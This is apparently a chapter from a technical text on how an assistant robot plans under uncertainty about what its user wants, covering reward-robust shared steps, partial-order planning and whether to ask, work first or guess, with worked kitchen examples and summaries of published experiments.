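*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) includes a cooking problem in which a step is good on average but bad under a substantial share of the candidate reward functions. The designer's reward function gives 1 for a cake and nothing for toast or pasta. The kitchen already contains a cake, probably made by a person, and from this the robot infers a reward of about 0.1 for cakes. One method combines the two sources into a bell curve with a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so there is about a 22 per cent probability that the reward for a cake is negative. A cautious planner, which tries to stay able to serve the other rewards on the curve, does not bake. With every other method, baking is good under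 all the remaining candidates, and the planner makes the cake.

Both sources favoured the cake, so the candidate rewards that penalise it came from the shape of the curve, not from evidence about the person. A designer whose robot rejects an apparently harmless step should check which candidate rewards the step fails under and whether there is any reason to believe them.

Steps that are best under most candidates seem to be common in some practical problems. Mercier and Van Hentenryck reported how often the chosen decision was also best for individual scenarios. The rate averaged about 80 per cent in an online reservation system with six possible decisions, and about 90 per cent in a system that schedules data packets. In vehicle routing, it tended to rise from 65 to 100 per cent over the stages of the problem. They warned that a high rate is not very reassuring when a wrong decision carries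 a heavy penalty.

### Steps that only look shared

A step can have the same name in every recipe and still fail the test, sometimes because the recipes need different amounts. Suppose an apple pie takes 80 to 120 grams of sugar, a blueberry pie 100 to 140 and a cherry pie 150 to 200. All three recipes include "add sugar", but no single amount suits them all. To catch this, the designer can make the quantity part of the action, so that adding 100 grams and adding 150 grams are different actions, and then test each one. When every recipe allows a range, a shared amount exists only if the largest lower limit is no greater than the smallest upper limit. Here those limits are 150 and 120, so there is none. The robot can still add 80 grams now and the rest later, provided that adding sugar in two stages does no harm.

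Recipes may also share a step but need it at different times. Every pie needs a hot oven, but the robot might have to switch it on at half past four for an apple pie and at five for a cherry pie. The test should therefore include the time in the state and compare doing the step now with doing it later under every candidate reward. If each candidate has a period in which doing the step loses no reward, the step is shared only while all the periods overlap. Turner and colleagues give the example of an empty restaurant, which should be ready for a range of orders when it expects customers. Food prepared too early may be wasted, such as onions chopped at noon for a meal at eight.

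Mercier and Van Hentenryck showed that a conflict over timing can cause little loss, using the example of a router that sends one packet of data at a time. Each packet lasts for two time steps, so the router must send the best packet left from the previous step now or lose it, while the best new packet can wait. If the old packet is worth at least as much as the new one, sending it first is best whatever arrives next. Otherwise, the best choice may depend on later arrivals. In a case with four types of packet, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 and arriving with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the anticipatory gap averaged at most 0.125 per step, less than 6 per cent of what a router that knew all future arrivals would earn.

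Finally, the person may cancel the task. Every pie on the list needs a crust, but if Alice phones to say she is eating out, the robot has wasted the flour. The test can cover this case by adding a candidate reward under which the person wants nothing done, and comparing each step with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues analyse a method that makes a similar comparison for many rewards at once. It penalises an action by how much it changes the assistant's ability to earn each reward, relative to doing nothing.

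If wasting the flour loses 1 point, making the crust now fails the strict test because Alice might cancel, but it passes with a tolerance of 1. Nearly all work uses up something, so the strict test will reject almost everything when cancellation is one of the candidates, and the designer has to set a tolerance that covers the materials the person would not mind wasting. The designer can also use probabilities. If Alice does want a pie, making the crust early earns 2 points more than making it after she comes home. If she cancels with probability $k$, the early crust is better when $2(1-k) > k$, or $k < 2/3$. If the robot can freeze an unused crust for another day, a cancellation loses almost nothing, and making the crust early nearly passes the strict test.

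## Ordering a plan so that reward-dependent steps come last

The robot needs a plan for each pie that records which steps depend on which others, so that it can find the later steps the three pies share and see which of them have to wait for the filling. Planning researchers worked out how to write such plans in the 1970s to shorten a computer's search for a plan.

### Plans that leave the order open

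Suppose someone has to paint a ceiling and a ladder. A planning program that arbitrarily puts the ladder first has to revise the plan, because nobody can stand on a freshly painted ladder. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) uses this example to explain why planners that left the order of steps open replaced several early planners that ordered steps arbitrarily and repaired the order later.

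*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) proposed representing a plan as a *partial ordering*, in which some steps must come before others and the rest may come in any order. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, treats separate goals as parallel branches and expands each branch into more detailed steps. After each expansion, it runs checking procedures called critics. One critic looks for a step in one branch that destroys something a step in another branch needs. In the painting example, it would put the ceiling first. Another critic deletes the duplicate when two branches include the same step and doing it once is enough. Researchers use the term *least commitment* for this policy of postponing a choice until there is a reason to make it.

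NOAH postponed decisions about the order of steps, while MOLGEN, a program that planned gene-cloning experiments, mostly postponed the choice of materials. *Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) follows MOLGEN through an experiment to make bacteria produce rat insulin. The plan inserts the insulin gene into a vector, a DNA molecule that carries genes into bacteria, and then mixes the vector with the bacteria. Some bacteria never take up the vector, so the plan needs an antibiotic that kills those and spares the rest. MOLGEN postpones choosing the drug by writing the placeholder "Antibiotic-1" into the plan with two constraints: bacteria with the vector must resist the drug, and bacteria without it must not. Both groups are the same kind of bacterium, so the resistance can only come from the vector, and MOLGEN adds a constraint that the vector must carry a gene for resistance to Antibiotic-1.

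Without any constraints, there were 3,456 combinations of bacterium, vector, antibiotic, enzyme and linker (a short piece of DNA used to join the gene to the vector). The constraints reduced these to 4, and the program never kept track of more than 21 at once. One of the 4 was the combination that biologists had reported using in 1977.

### Causal links and threats

Later partial-order planners store a plan as a list of steps, a list of ordering constraints and a list of *causal links*. A causal link records why a step is in the plan. The idea goes back to NONLIN, a planner based on NOAH that Tate described in *Generating Project Networks* (1977). The link

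$$A_p \xrightarrow{\;Q\;} A_c$$

means that step $A_p$ produces a condition $Q$ that step $A_c$ needs. For example, making the dough produces dough, which the robot needs to line the tin.

The planner begins with two dummy steps. The *start* step has everything true at the outset as its effects, and the *end* step has the goal as its preconditions. The planner then repeats four operations.

1. It picks a condition that some step needs and that no causal link supplies yet.
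2. It chooses a step that produces the condition, either a new one or one already in the plan. It adds the causal link, and an ordering constraint that puts the producer before the step that needs the condition.
3. If the chosen step is new, the planner adds that step's own preconditions to the conditions it still has to supply.
4. It looks for *threats*. A step $A_t$ threatens a link if it destroys $Q$ and the ordering constraints would allow it to fall between $A_p$ and $A_c$. The planner removes the threat by ordering $A_t$ before $A_p$ (*demotion*) or after $A_c$ (*promotion*). If the other constraints rule out both, it goes back and tries a different earlier choice.

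The plan is complete when a link supplies every condition and no threats remain. Every order that respects the constraints then achieves the goal.

In the painting example, the ladder is dry at the outset, so a link labelled "ladder dry" runs from the start step to painting the ceiling. Painting the ladder makes it wet, which threatens the link. Demotion would put painting the ladder before the start of the plan, which is impossible. Promotion resolves the threat by putting it after painting the ceiling.

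### When the goal itself is unknown

These planners were given the goal in advance. Weld (1999), in *Recent Advances in AI Planning*, defines a planner's output as a sequence of actions that will achieve the goal, so the end step's preconditions must be definite before planning starts. In Alice's kitchen they are not, because the end step might need an apple, a blueberry or a cherry pie.

The robot's postponed choice also differs from MOLGEN's. MOLGEN could settle the choice of antibiotic by working on the rest of its plan, and any of the four remaining combinations satisfied its constraints. The robot can't settle the choice of filling by planning for longer, because only one filling is right and only Alice knows which. It also can't take the cherries out once the pie is baked. Cohen describes how MOLGEN guesses when it runs out of well-founded steps and backtracks if the guess causes trouble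 later, which takes some computing time.

The same kind of plan is still useful if the robot draws up one for each candidate reward and compares them:

1. For each candidate, draw up a partial-order plan that is best for it, or within the accepted tolerance of best.
2. Mark the steps that appear in every plan with the same ingredients, amounts and tools.
3. Do a marked step as soon as the robot has done everything that has to come before it in every plan. Repeat until no marked step is ready.
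4. Get the answer, then follow the plan for that candidate.

For the three pies, the plans contain these steps.

| Step | Pies that need it | Comes after | When the robot does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grease the tin | All | Nothing | Now |
| Make the dough | All | Nothing | Now |
| Line the tin with dough | All | Greasing, dough | Now |
| Roll out the lid | All | Dough | Now |
| Slice the apples | Apple | Nothing | If Alice says apple |
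| Rinse the blueberries | Blueberry | Nothing | If Alice says blueberry |
| Stone the cherries | Cherry | Nothing | If Alice says cherry |
| Add the fruit | All, but with different fruit | Lining, preparing the fruit | After the answer |
| Put on the lid and brush it with egg | All | Fruit, rolled lid | After the fruit |
| Bake | All | Lid | After the lid |

Baking and putting on the lid are in all three plans, but they have to wait because they follow a reward-dependent step. Dividing the work into smaller steps can let the robot do more of it early. If making and attaching the lid were a single step, all of it would have to wait, but with rolling as a separate step, the robot can roll the lid now.

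The early steps are safe because all their prerequisites are also early steps. Whatever Alice answers, the robot has completed the beginning of a valid sequence of steps for that pie and can continue from there. If each plan is the best for its pie, and the reward depends on which steps the robot takes but not when, each early step also passes the strict test for a reward-robust step.

The third rule requires the earlier steps to be finished, not just shared, because recipes can put the same steps in different orders. Suppose one recipe calls for glazing the crust before chilling it, and another calls for chilling it first. Both steps are shared, but neither is ready until the robot knows which recipe to follow.

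Partial-order plans make the shared work easier to find. An ordinary recipe for apple pie might begin "slice the apples, grease the tin, make the dough". If the robot compared the first steps of three such lists, it would find them all different and conclude that it had nothing to do. The partial-order plan shows that slicing apples and making dough don't depend on each other, so the robot can make the dough first.

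### Putting shared steps first when there is a choice

Sometimes a planner can remove a threat in more than one way. Suppose the kitchen has one mixing bowl, and the robot needs it clean both for the dough and for tossing the cherries in sugar. It can do either step first and wash the bowl in between. Both orders take one wash, so they are equally good if the robot knows Alice wants cherry. If it doesn't know, it can still make the dough now, but only if the dough comes before the reward-dependent cherry step. Otherwise the dough has to wait for Alice. The planner should therefore break such ties in favour of the shared step.

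A plan also needs to account for the robot's waiting time, because ordering constraints alone don't stop it from preparing food too early. Suppose Alice likes whipped cream with every pie, and whipped cream collapses after an hour. Whipping the cream is a shared step with no prerequisites, so the procedure would have the robot do it immediately.

The designer can prevent this by adding "wait for the answer" to each plan as a separate step. After this step, the robot knows the filling, which is a precondition of every reward-dependent step. Waiting also spoils anything that won't keep, including the whipped cream, so it threatens the causal link from whipping the cream to serving it. The planner can't move the wait to after serving, because the robot has to know the filling before it can make the pie. The planner therefore puts the whipping after the wait.

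### Choosing plans for their overlap

The procedure depends on which plan the robot starts with for each candidate, and the quickest plans may share no steps. Suppose the robot can use a home-made, bought or biscuit-crumb crust. The table gives the minutes of work for each pie.

| Crust | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry | Most extra time over the quickest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made | 45 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
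| Bought | 52 | 40 | 55 | 7 |
| Biscuit-crumb | 55 | 50 | 48 | 10 |

The quickest apple pie uses a home-made crust, the quickest blueberry pie uses a bought crust, and the quickest cherry pie uses a crumb crust. A robot that compares only these three plans finds no crust they have in common. If it accepts up to 5 extra minutes, it can plan every pie with a home-made crust, so making that crust becomes a shared step.

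Suppose the home-made crust accounts for 20 minutes of the total time. If the robot makes it before Alice comes home, she waits 25 minutes for an apple or blueberry pie and 30 for a cherry pie. If the robot waits to learn the filling and then uses the quickest plan, she waits 45 minutes for apple, 40 for blueberry and 48 for cherry. If the three fillings are equally likely, making the crust early adds an average of 2⅓ minutes to the robot's work and takes 17⅔ minutes off Alice's wait. This is worthwhile unless a minute of the robot's time is worth more than about seven and a half minutes of hers, and the robot would otherwise be idle while she is out.

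A designer can find such overlaps by running the planner once for each candidate step to find the fastest plan that contains it. The table above takes nine runs, one for each pairing of crust and pie. The number grows quickly when several choices interact. With three kinds of crust, three kinds of lid and three tins, there are 27 combinations to share, and testing each of them for three pies takes 81 runs. The designer can reduce the number of runs by testing only long steps, since an overlap saves Alice no more than the time the shared steps take.

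### Whether postponing choices saves search

In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond tested the long-held assumption that partial-order planners are faster because they avoid commitments they might have to reverse. They built two planners that differed in one respect. The total-order planner fixes each new step's position relative to every other step, while the partial-order planner fixes it only relative to steps that affect one another.

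They proved that the partial-order planner never has more plans to search through than the total-order planner, and can have exponentially fewer. A plan with five unordered steps stands for 120 sequences. Handling a partly ordered plan takes longer than handling a sequence, but in their experiments the extra time was small. On 44 randomly generated block-stacking problems, the partial-order planner examined fewer plans and finished sooner when both planners used depth-first search, which follows one line of choices to its end before trying another.

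The advantage disappeared when both planners instead tried random sequences of choices until one worked, with both examining about the same number of plans. Minton and colleagues concluded that solutions tend to lie close together in the search space. One wrong choice can leave a depth-first search stuck in a large region with no solutions, which is larger for the total-order planner, while random search doesn't get stuck there.

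A simple rule of thumb, trying first the orderings that left the fewest conditions unmet, mattered more than the choice between the two planners. Under depth-first search, on problems with six-step solutions, it improved the partial-order planner's performance by 88 per cent and the total-order planner's by 87 per cent. The total-order planner with the rule beat the partial-order planner without it. These experiments used only block-stacking problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. A part of the analysis that does not depend on the experiments shows that postponing more ordering decisions can make the search longer. One planner that put off ordering some interacting steps could have more plans to search through than the total-order planner, because it reached the same sequence in several ways.

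*FLECS*, which introduces a planner that can commit early or late, likewise reports that early-commitment planners solved some problems more efficiently, particularly those where it was hard to choose the right action. Around 2000, planners that searched forward through complete states of the world became faster than partial-order planners. From a complete state, a program can quickly estimate how far away the goal is, for example by solving a simplified version of the problem in which no action undoes anything. A partly ordered plan doesn't determine a single state at each point, which makes the estimate harder.

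*The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) adds "commit" actions to these forward planners. Once the planner commits to a goal it has achieved, that goal has to stay achieved in that branch of the search. If the commitment turns out to be wrong, the search can continue from plans that don't include it. In many domains, this led to better solutions in less time.

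These findings are about how long a computer takes to find a plan for a known goal. They suggest that a designer should use a fast forward planner to draw up the apple, blueberry and cherry plans, but they are not a reason for the robot to choose a filling early.

### Partial orders during execution

Partial-order plans are also useful during execution. NOAH gave assembly instructions to a human apprentice. According to Cohen, it could give a trained engineer just the instruction to bolt on a bracket, give a novice the detailed steps, and patch the plan if something unexpected happened. Similarly, if the tin is still in the dishwasher, the plan shows a robot in Alice's kitchen that it can make the dough first.

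Minton and colleagues point out that this flexibility doesn't require a partial-order planner. A program can take a finished sequence from any planner and remove the orderings it doesn't need, in far less time than it took to find the plan. No more orderings can be removed from the result, but another valid plan with the same steps might have fewer. Finding a plan with the fewest possible orderings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

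Removing orderings may not be enough to move the shared steps to the front. If the planner returns "sugar the cherries, wash the bowl, make the dough", putting the dough first requires reversing an ordering. The designer can check for such cases by running the planner again from a kitchen where the dough is already made and the bowl is dirty, then adding the cost of making the dough to the cost of the new plan. If the total is no higher than the cost of the original plan, the robot can make the dough before it knows the filling.

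## Choosing between asking first, working first, and guessing

When the robot doesn't know which filling Alice wants, it can start with the steps that all the fillings share. It could also ask her and wait for an answer before starting, or pick a filling and fix it if she objects. The best choice depends on how long the work, the answer and the fix take.

Suppose the robot can now send Alice a message, but she takes 40 minutes to reply. The crust takes 30 minutes and the filling 15, and the three fillings are equally likely. If the robot uses the wrong filling, fixing the mistake takes $r$ minutes, including any time before Alice notices.

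| Plan | Calculation | Minutes until the right pie is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, wait, then make crust and filling | 40 + 30 + 15 | 85 |
| Ask, make the crust meanwhile, then fill | 40 + 15 | 55 |
| Guess a filling, replace it if wrong | 30 + 15 + ⅔ × $r$ | 45 + ⅔$r$ on average |

Making the crust while waiting saves 30 minutes at no risk. Guessing the filling also removes the last 10 idle minutes, but two times out of three the guess is wrong and leads to a repair. Guessing therefore beats 55 minutes on average only if the repair time $r$ is below 15 minutes. The repair takes longer than that, because the robot has to scoop out the wrong filling and then spend 15 minutes adding the right one, so guessing is slower here.

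### A general formula

Let $s$ be the minutes of shared work, $d$ the minutes of work that depends on the answer, $a$ the delay before the answer arrives, and $q$ the probability that the best guess is wrong. The average times are

$$T_{\text{wait}} = a + s + d, \qquad T_{\text{work}} = \max(a, s) + d, \qquad T_{\text{guess}} = s + d + qr.$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that, compared with waiting, working first saves $\min(a, s)$ minutes, the shorter of the delay and the shared work. If Alice answers at once, $a$ is zero and so is the saving. The robot can then ask, get the answer and make the pie in any order. The saving is also zero if the candidates share no work.

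Guessing beats working first when

$$qr < \max(a - s,\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the idle time left once the shared work is done. If the shared work takes an hour and the reply takes 40 minutes, there is no idle time, so guessing can't save time, however quick the repair is. The condition also depends on how often the guess is wrong. If Alice chooses apple nine times out of ten, $q$ is 0.1, and in the original example the robot should guess whenever a repair takes less than 100 minutes.

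These formulas ignore the burden on Alice of reading and answering a question. If that burden is equivalent to losing $c$ minutes, guessing is better when $qr$ is below $\max(a-s, 0) + c$. When she can answer at once, the condition becomes $qr < c$, so the robot should guess only if the expected repair time is less than $c$.

An uncertain delay makes working first slower than the average delay suggests. Suppose the reply takes either 10 or 70 minutes, with equal probability. The average delay is still 40 minutes, so waiting idly still takes 85 minutes on average. Working first takes 45 minutes if the reply comes early and 85 if it comes late, an average of 65, because the crust still has to finish baking after an early reply.

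In this case the robot can do better by deciding again once the crust is ready. If it has heard nothing by minute 30, it knows the reply is another 40 minutes away, and guessing is quicker when $\tfrac{2}{3}r$ is below 40 minutes. With $r$ at 30 minutes, a robot that asks, makes the crust and guesses only if the reply is late takes 55 minutes on average. Always waiting for the reply takes 65 minutes on average, as does guessing without asking.

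### What an answer is worth

Some answers are worth waiting for and others aren't worth a message. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant expects to do after an answer than without it. Write $b$ for the robot's belief, $b_o$ for its belief after hearing answer $o$, and $V^\pi_b$ for the average value of policy $\pi$ under belief $b$. The value of information of a question is then

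$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_{b_o}\right] - \max_\pi V^\pi_b .$$

With Alice's original scoring, a randomly chosen filling earns 4 points on average and the right one earns 12, so an answer that arrives in time is worth 8 points.

An answer can be valuable even when it lowers the reward the robot expects. Suppose an apple pie is worth 12 points if Alice wants apple, a cherry pie is worth 6 if she wants cherry, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. The robot thinks apple has a probability of 0.8, so it plans an apple pie and expects 9.6 points. If she says cherry, it switches and expects only 6. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) measures the gain from an answer by comparing the new plan with the old one under the new belief, so the gain can never be negative. Given that she wants cherry, the old plan would have earned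 nothing, so the answer gained 6 points. If she says apple, the plan stays the same and the gain is zero. The average gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, which matches the formula.

Their robot asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting the reward lost by asking, and asks nothing if no question would gain more than it loses. They proved that this rule is optimal if the robot can ask only one question, must ask it immediately, and sticks to the plan it then chooses. They tested it on a grid of nine squares with unknown rewards, where the robot had to travel to a goal. The best question was about one of the two squares next to the start, because the robot had to pass through one of them and could choose which. This question raised the robot's total reward by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question and 1.34 for the best single question picked with hindsight.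 These figures are also the most reward worth giving up to ask each question.

A question has no value if its answer would not change what the robot does, even if it removes a great deal of uncertainty. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, points out that choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove can work badly when only a few of the unknowns affect the decision. Choosing them by the value of information instead takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out a new plan for every answer to every question it might ask.

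Cohn's approach starts from the decision the robot needs help with and looks for a question that settles it. He proved that if a single question can have at most *k* answers, the best one asks the person to choose among *k* ways for the agent to behave. For example, if Alice can pick from only two options, "apple or blueberry?" lets the robot make the right pie two times out of three. That earns 8 points on average, 4 more than a random guess, and no other two-answer question does better. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to step-by-step plans, where the options are whole policies. Because it's easier to ask people about concrete courses of events, they also showed how to turn the best question about policies into one about sequences of states and actions.

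### Planning the question and the wait together

The value of information as defined so far assumes that the answer comes immediately. If it comes later, its value depends on what the robot has done while waiting. Learning that Alice wants cherry pie is worth much less if the robot has already put apples in the crust. The robot's question also affects what it should do while waiting, because it should leave open the choice it asked about.

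Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, therefore choose both together. Their robot picks a question $q$ and a *transient policy* $\pi$, which says what to do between asking the question and receiving the answer. If $\tau$ is the number of steps until the answer arrives, the value of the pair in state $s$ is

$$Q_b(s, q, \pi) = c(q) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k<\tau} \gamma^k R_b(s_k, a_k)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\, V^*_{b'}(s_\tau)\right].$$

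$c(q)$ is the penalty for asking, which is negative or zero. The sum is the reward the robot earns while it waits. It learns nothing new in that time, so $R_b$ is the average of the candidate rewards under its present belief. The last term is the value of being in state $s_\tau$ when the answer arrives, if the robot then follows the best policy for its updated belief $b'$. The expectation averages over the possible answers, the time the answer takes, and the states the robot might reach by then.

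In the 40-minute example, suppose each minute adds 1 to the total and asking the question adds nothing. Every transient policy then adds 40 while the robot waits, and the policies differ only in the last term, the work left when the answer arrives. A robot that stood idle has 45 minutes of work left, for a total of 85 in the table, and one that made the crust has 15, for a total of 55.

The formula can also evaluate a plan that isn't in the table, which is to ask, make the crust, and start on an apple filling at minute 30 without waiting. If Alice says apple at minute 40, only 5 minutes of work remain. Otherwise the robot spends $u$ minutes removing the apples and 15 adding the right fruit. The average total is

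$$40 + \tfrac{1}{3}(5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(u + 15) = 51\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}u,$$

which is below 55 when $u$ is less than 5. The message helps even a robot that intends to guess. If a repair consists of removing the wrong fruit and adding the right one, this plan is always 3⅓ minutes quicker on average than guessing without asking, because the robot learns of a mistake 5 minutes sooner.

Cohn and colleagues named their algorithm JQTP, for Joint Query and Transient Policy. It works as follows:

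1. For each question the robot could ask, list the answers and work out the belief that would follow from each.
2. For each of those beliefs, compute the best value from every state the robot could have reached when the answer arrives.
3. Average these values over the answers. This gives each state a single number, which the algorithm treats as a reward for being there when the answer arrives.
4. Find the transient policy that earns the most, counting both the rewards during the wait and this final reward. Because the choice can depend on how long the robot has been waiting, the algorithm includes the time in the state.
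5. Add the cost of the question, and choose the question and transient policy with the highest total.

Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary planning problems, which standard methods can solve. The algorithm assumes that the robot will ask no further questions, so Cohn and colleagues propose running it again after each answer. The algorithm also allows only one unanswered question at a time and assumes that every answer is truthful.

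Step 2 takes most of the computation because it has one planning problem for each possible belief. To reduce this, Cohn and colleagues group beliefs whose average reward functions are similar and solve one problem per group. They proved that if two average reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the best values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, that bound is $10\varepsilon$.

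### The machine-configuration experiment

Cohn and colleagues tested JQTP on a simulated robot that assembles a machine from three parts, each of which comes in three types. For each part, the robot takes one action to select it and another to assign its type, so it needs at least six actions. It can't change a type once assigned. Each step before the machine is finished reduces the reward by 0.2, and finishing it adds the sum of the user's rewards for the three types. In each of 180 trials, the robot had ten equally likely candidate reward functions, with values drawn at random between 0 and 3. At the start, it could ask one question without penalty about which type the user would choose for a part, and the answer arrived two steps later.

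| Planner | What it does | Rank by average value |
|---|---|---|
| JQTP | Chooses the question and the interim work together | 1 |
| Fixed work plan with a question | Follows the plan it would use without asking, and picks the best question for that plan | 2 |
| Never ask | Follows the best plan for its initial belief | 3 |
| Always wait | Asks the best question and does nothing until the answer arrives | 4 |

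JQTP was bound to rank first, because it is optimal when the robot can ask only one question and has to ask it at the start. Cohn and colleagues were surprised that always waiting did worse than never asking. The robot lost more by idling for two steps than it gained from the answer. The step penalty accounts for only about 0.4 of that loss. The experiment also used a discount factor of 0.9, so a two-step delay reduces the value of everything the robot earns afterwards by 19 per cent.

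JQTP avoided the delay by asking about a part it was unsure of and assigning the parts it was surer about in the meantime. Selecting a part and assigning its type takes exactly two steps, so the robot could finish one part while waiting for the answer and lose no time. The planner with a fixed work plan had the same two steps, but it assigned the parts in a set order. If the most useful question concerned the first part, the answer would come after the robot had assigned that part's type, so the planner had to ask about something else.

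Assigning a part that the robot is fairly sure about is not strictly a reward-robust step, because another type may be better under some of the ten candidates. JQTP accepts this small expected loss to save time, but a robot limited to steps that suit all ten candidates would not. In this experiment, such a robot could always select a part, since the user doesn't care about the order, but it might find no type that suits all ten.

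Sorting the 382 beliefs into 20 groups also let the planner do nearly as well as full JQTP in about 30 per cent of the computing time, partly because only 10 of the beliefs were distinct.

The experiment is small, and its ranking depends on the costs. Cohn and colleagues expect that waiting could be the right choice if the stakes were higher and the robot were unsure about every part. The result still supports the narrower conclusions that a planner that considers only whether to ask can do worse by asking, and that the choice of question should depend on which work the robot can do before the answer arrives.

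### When the robot could find the answer itself

Alice may have left a note or a shopping list that shows which filling she wants. Looking for it takes the robot time but may spare Alice a message. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this choice for software agents that work for one person. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for a missing detail or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time, and a question stays open until she answers it or the agent finds the detail and withdraws the question.

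Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with other work to do may ask its question early instead of putting it off. In one of their examples, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each period before the task is finished, 0.1 for each search, 1 for sending a question and 1 for having it answered. The person is available in half of all periods. There is an even chance that the records contain the detail, and if they do, a single search finds it.

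| Remaining work that doesn't need the detail | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if she is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first. If it has one period of other work, it should ask at once, because the person can answer while the agent does work it has to do anyway, whereas a search would delay that work. Similarly, the robot making the pie should message Alice and start on the crust if it isn't made yet, but look for the shopping list first if the crust is ready.

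The saving in this example is only 0.05, and the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. With these costs, the result also holds only when the chance that the records contain the detail is between 42 and 52.5 per cent. Either way, the agent should ask first below that range and search first above it. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, however, an extra unit of independent work meant the person had to give more answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they tried.

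An agent that has run out of other work can keep searching while its question is open. When the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

$$p_k\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures, $\eta$ is the cost of an answer, $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $a$ here is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and $c$ is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person an answer and saves the agent an average wait of $1/a$ periods. Each failure makes it less likely that the records hold the detail, so the agent eventually stops. In one example, it stops after five failed searches.

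When one person works with several agents, answering one agent's question delays her answers to the others. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A is the most urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the detail without help. Task B is less urgent and has a 10 per cent chance, and task C is the least urgent and has none. When only A and B need answers, the person should answer A first. When C also needs one, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably solve its own problem and leave her free for C. So no rule that scores each question only by its own task can always be right. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the optimum and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three common rules for when to ask.

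In this model an agent can't finish a task until it has the missing detail, so guessing isn't an option. The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. It therefore fits a purchase that can't go ahead without a specification, but not a draft that the person can review and send back.

### Guessing and being corrected

A correction carries information just as an answer does. If Alice sees an apple pie and says that she wanted cherry, the robot has learned as much as it would have by asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build this into a method for language-model assistants, which they call REVOIR. It keeps a handful of guesses about what the user means, each with a weight, and compares two values:

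$$V^{\text{act}} = R^{\text{act}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{value of acting again after a correction} - \text{cost of the correction}\right],$$

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{value of acting after the answer} - \text{cost of the question and the answer}\right].$$

Here $R^{\text{act}}$ is the expected reward of acting now, net of its cost. The assistant asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is higher. If the user can't respond after the assistant acts, the second part of $V^{\text{act}}$ disappears and asking becomes more attractive. To estimate the expectations, a language model simulates the user's answers and corrections to each guess. The comparison is a more detailed version of the condition $qr < c$ for a person who answers at once.

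They tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, and in the other the user could correct it. When corrections became possible, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell, while the others needed more of both. In the version without corrections, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This supports Cohn's warning about using uncertainty as a guide. For conversations with a goal, *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) combines the two aims by rewarding its planner for finishing the task and for reducing uncertainty, and penalising it for committing to the wrong goal.

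These users were all simulated. Human judges agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, so the simulation was reasonable but not exact. Real users may also be slower to notice a mistake, which would make guessing less attractive than in the experiment.

Whether to guess also depends on how often the guess is right, and language models have been poor at guessing. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated user who begins with a vague request, such as wanting something to keep a child busy, when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can talk to the user for any length of time before starting work, and is then scored on whether it ranks the right task first among 15 similar ones. On average, the 14 models did so 22 per cent of the time for shopping, 28 per cent for professional work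 and 32 per cent for coding, while people in the same position managed 48 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models started work after one or two turns, but longer conversations did not always lead to better guesses, since one of the models that talked longest was among the least accurate at shopping.

By the formula, guessing at an error rate of about 70 per cent is worthwhile only if a repair takes less than about 1.4 times as long as the idle time that guessing saves. Many of these tasks may still meet that condition, because the 15 candidates were close variants and a wrong choice might need only small changes. Dai and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning, so the same models might guess better with more reasoning. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examines the separate question of when an agent should ask during a long task.

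### AssistanceZero

The largest test of guess and correct is the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built. The person sees a transparent outline of a house and builds it block by block, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions and cannot ask questions. An action earns a point if it brings the structure one block closer to the plan and loses a point if it moves the structure further away. Placing a block that is right with probability $p$ therefore earns $2p - 1$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one half. Removing a wrong block earns the point back, so a corrected mistake wastes a few actions and does little other harm. This makes the setting unusually favourable to guessing.

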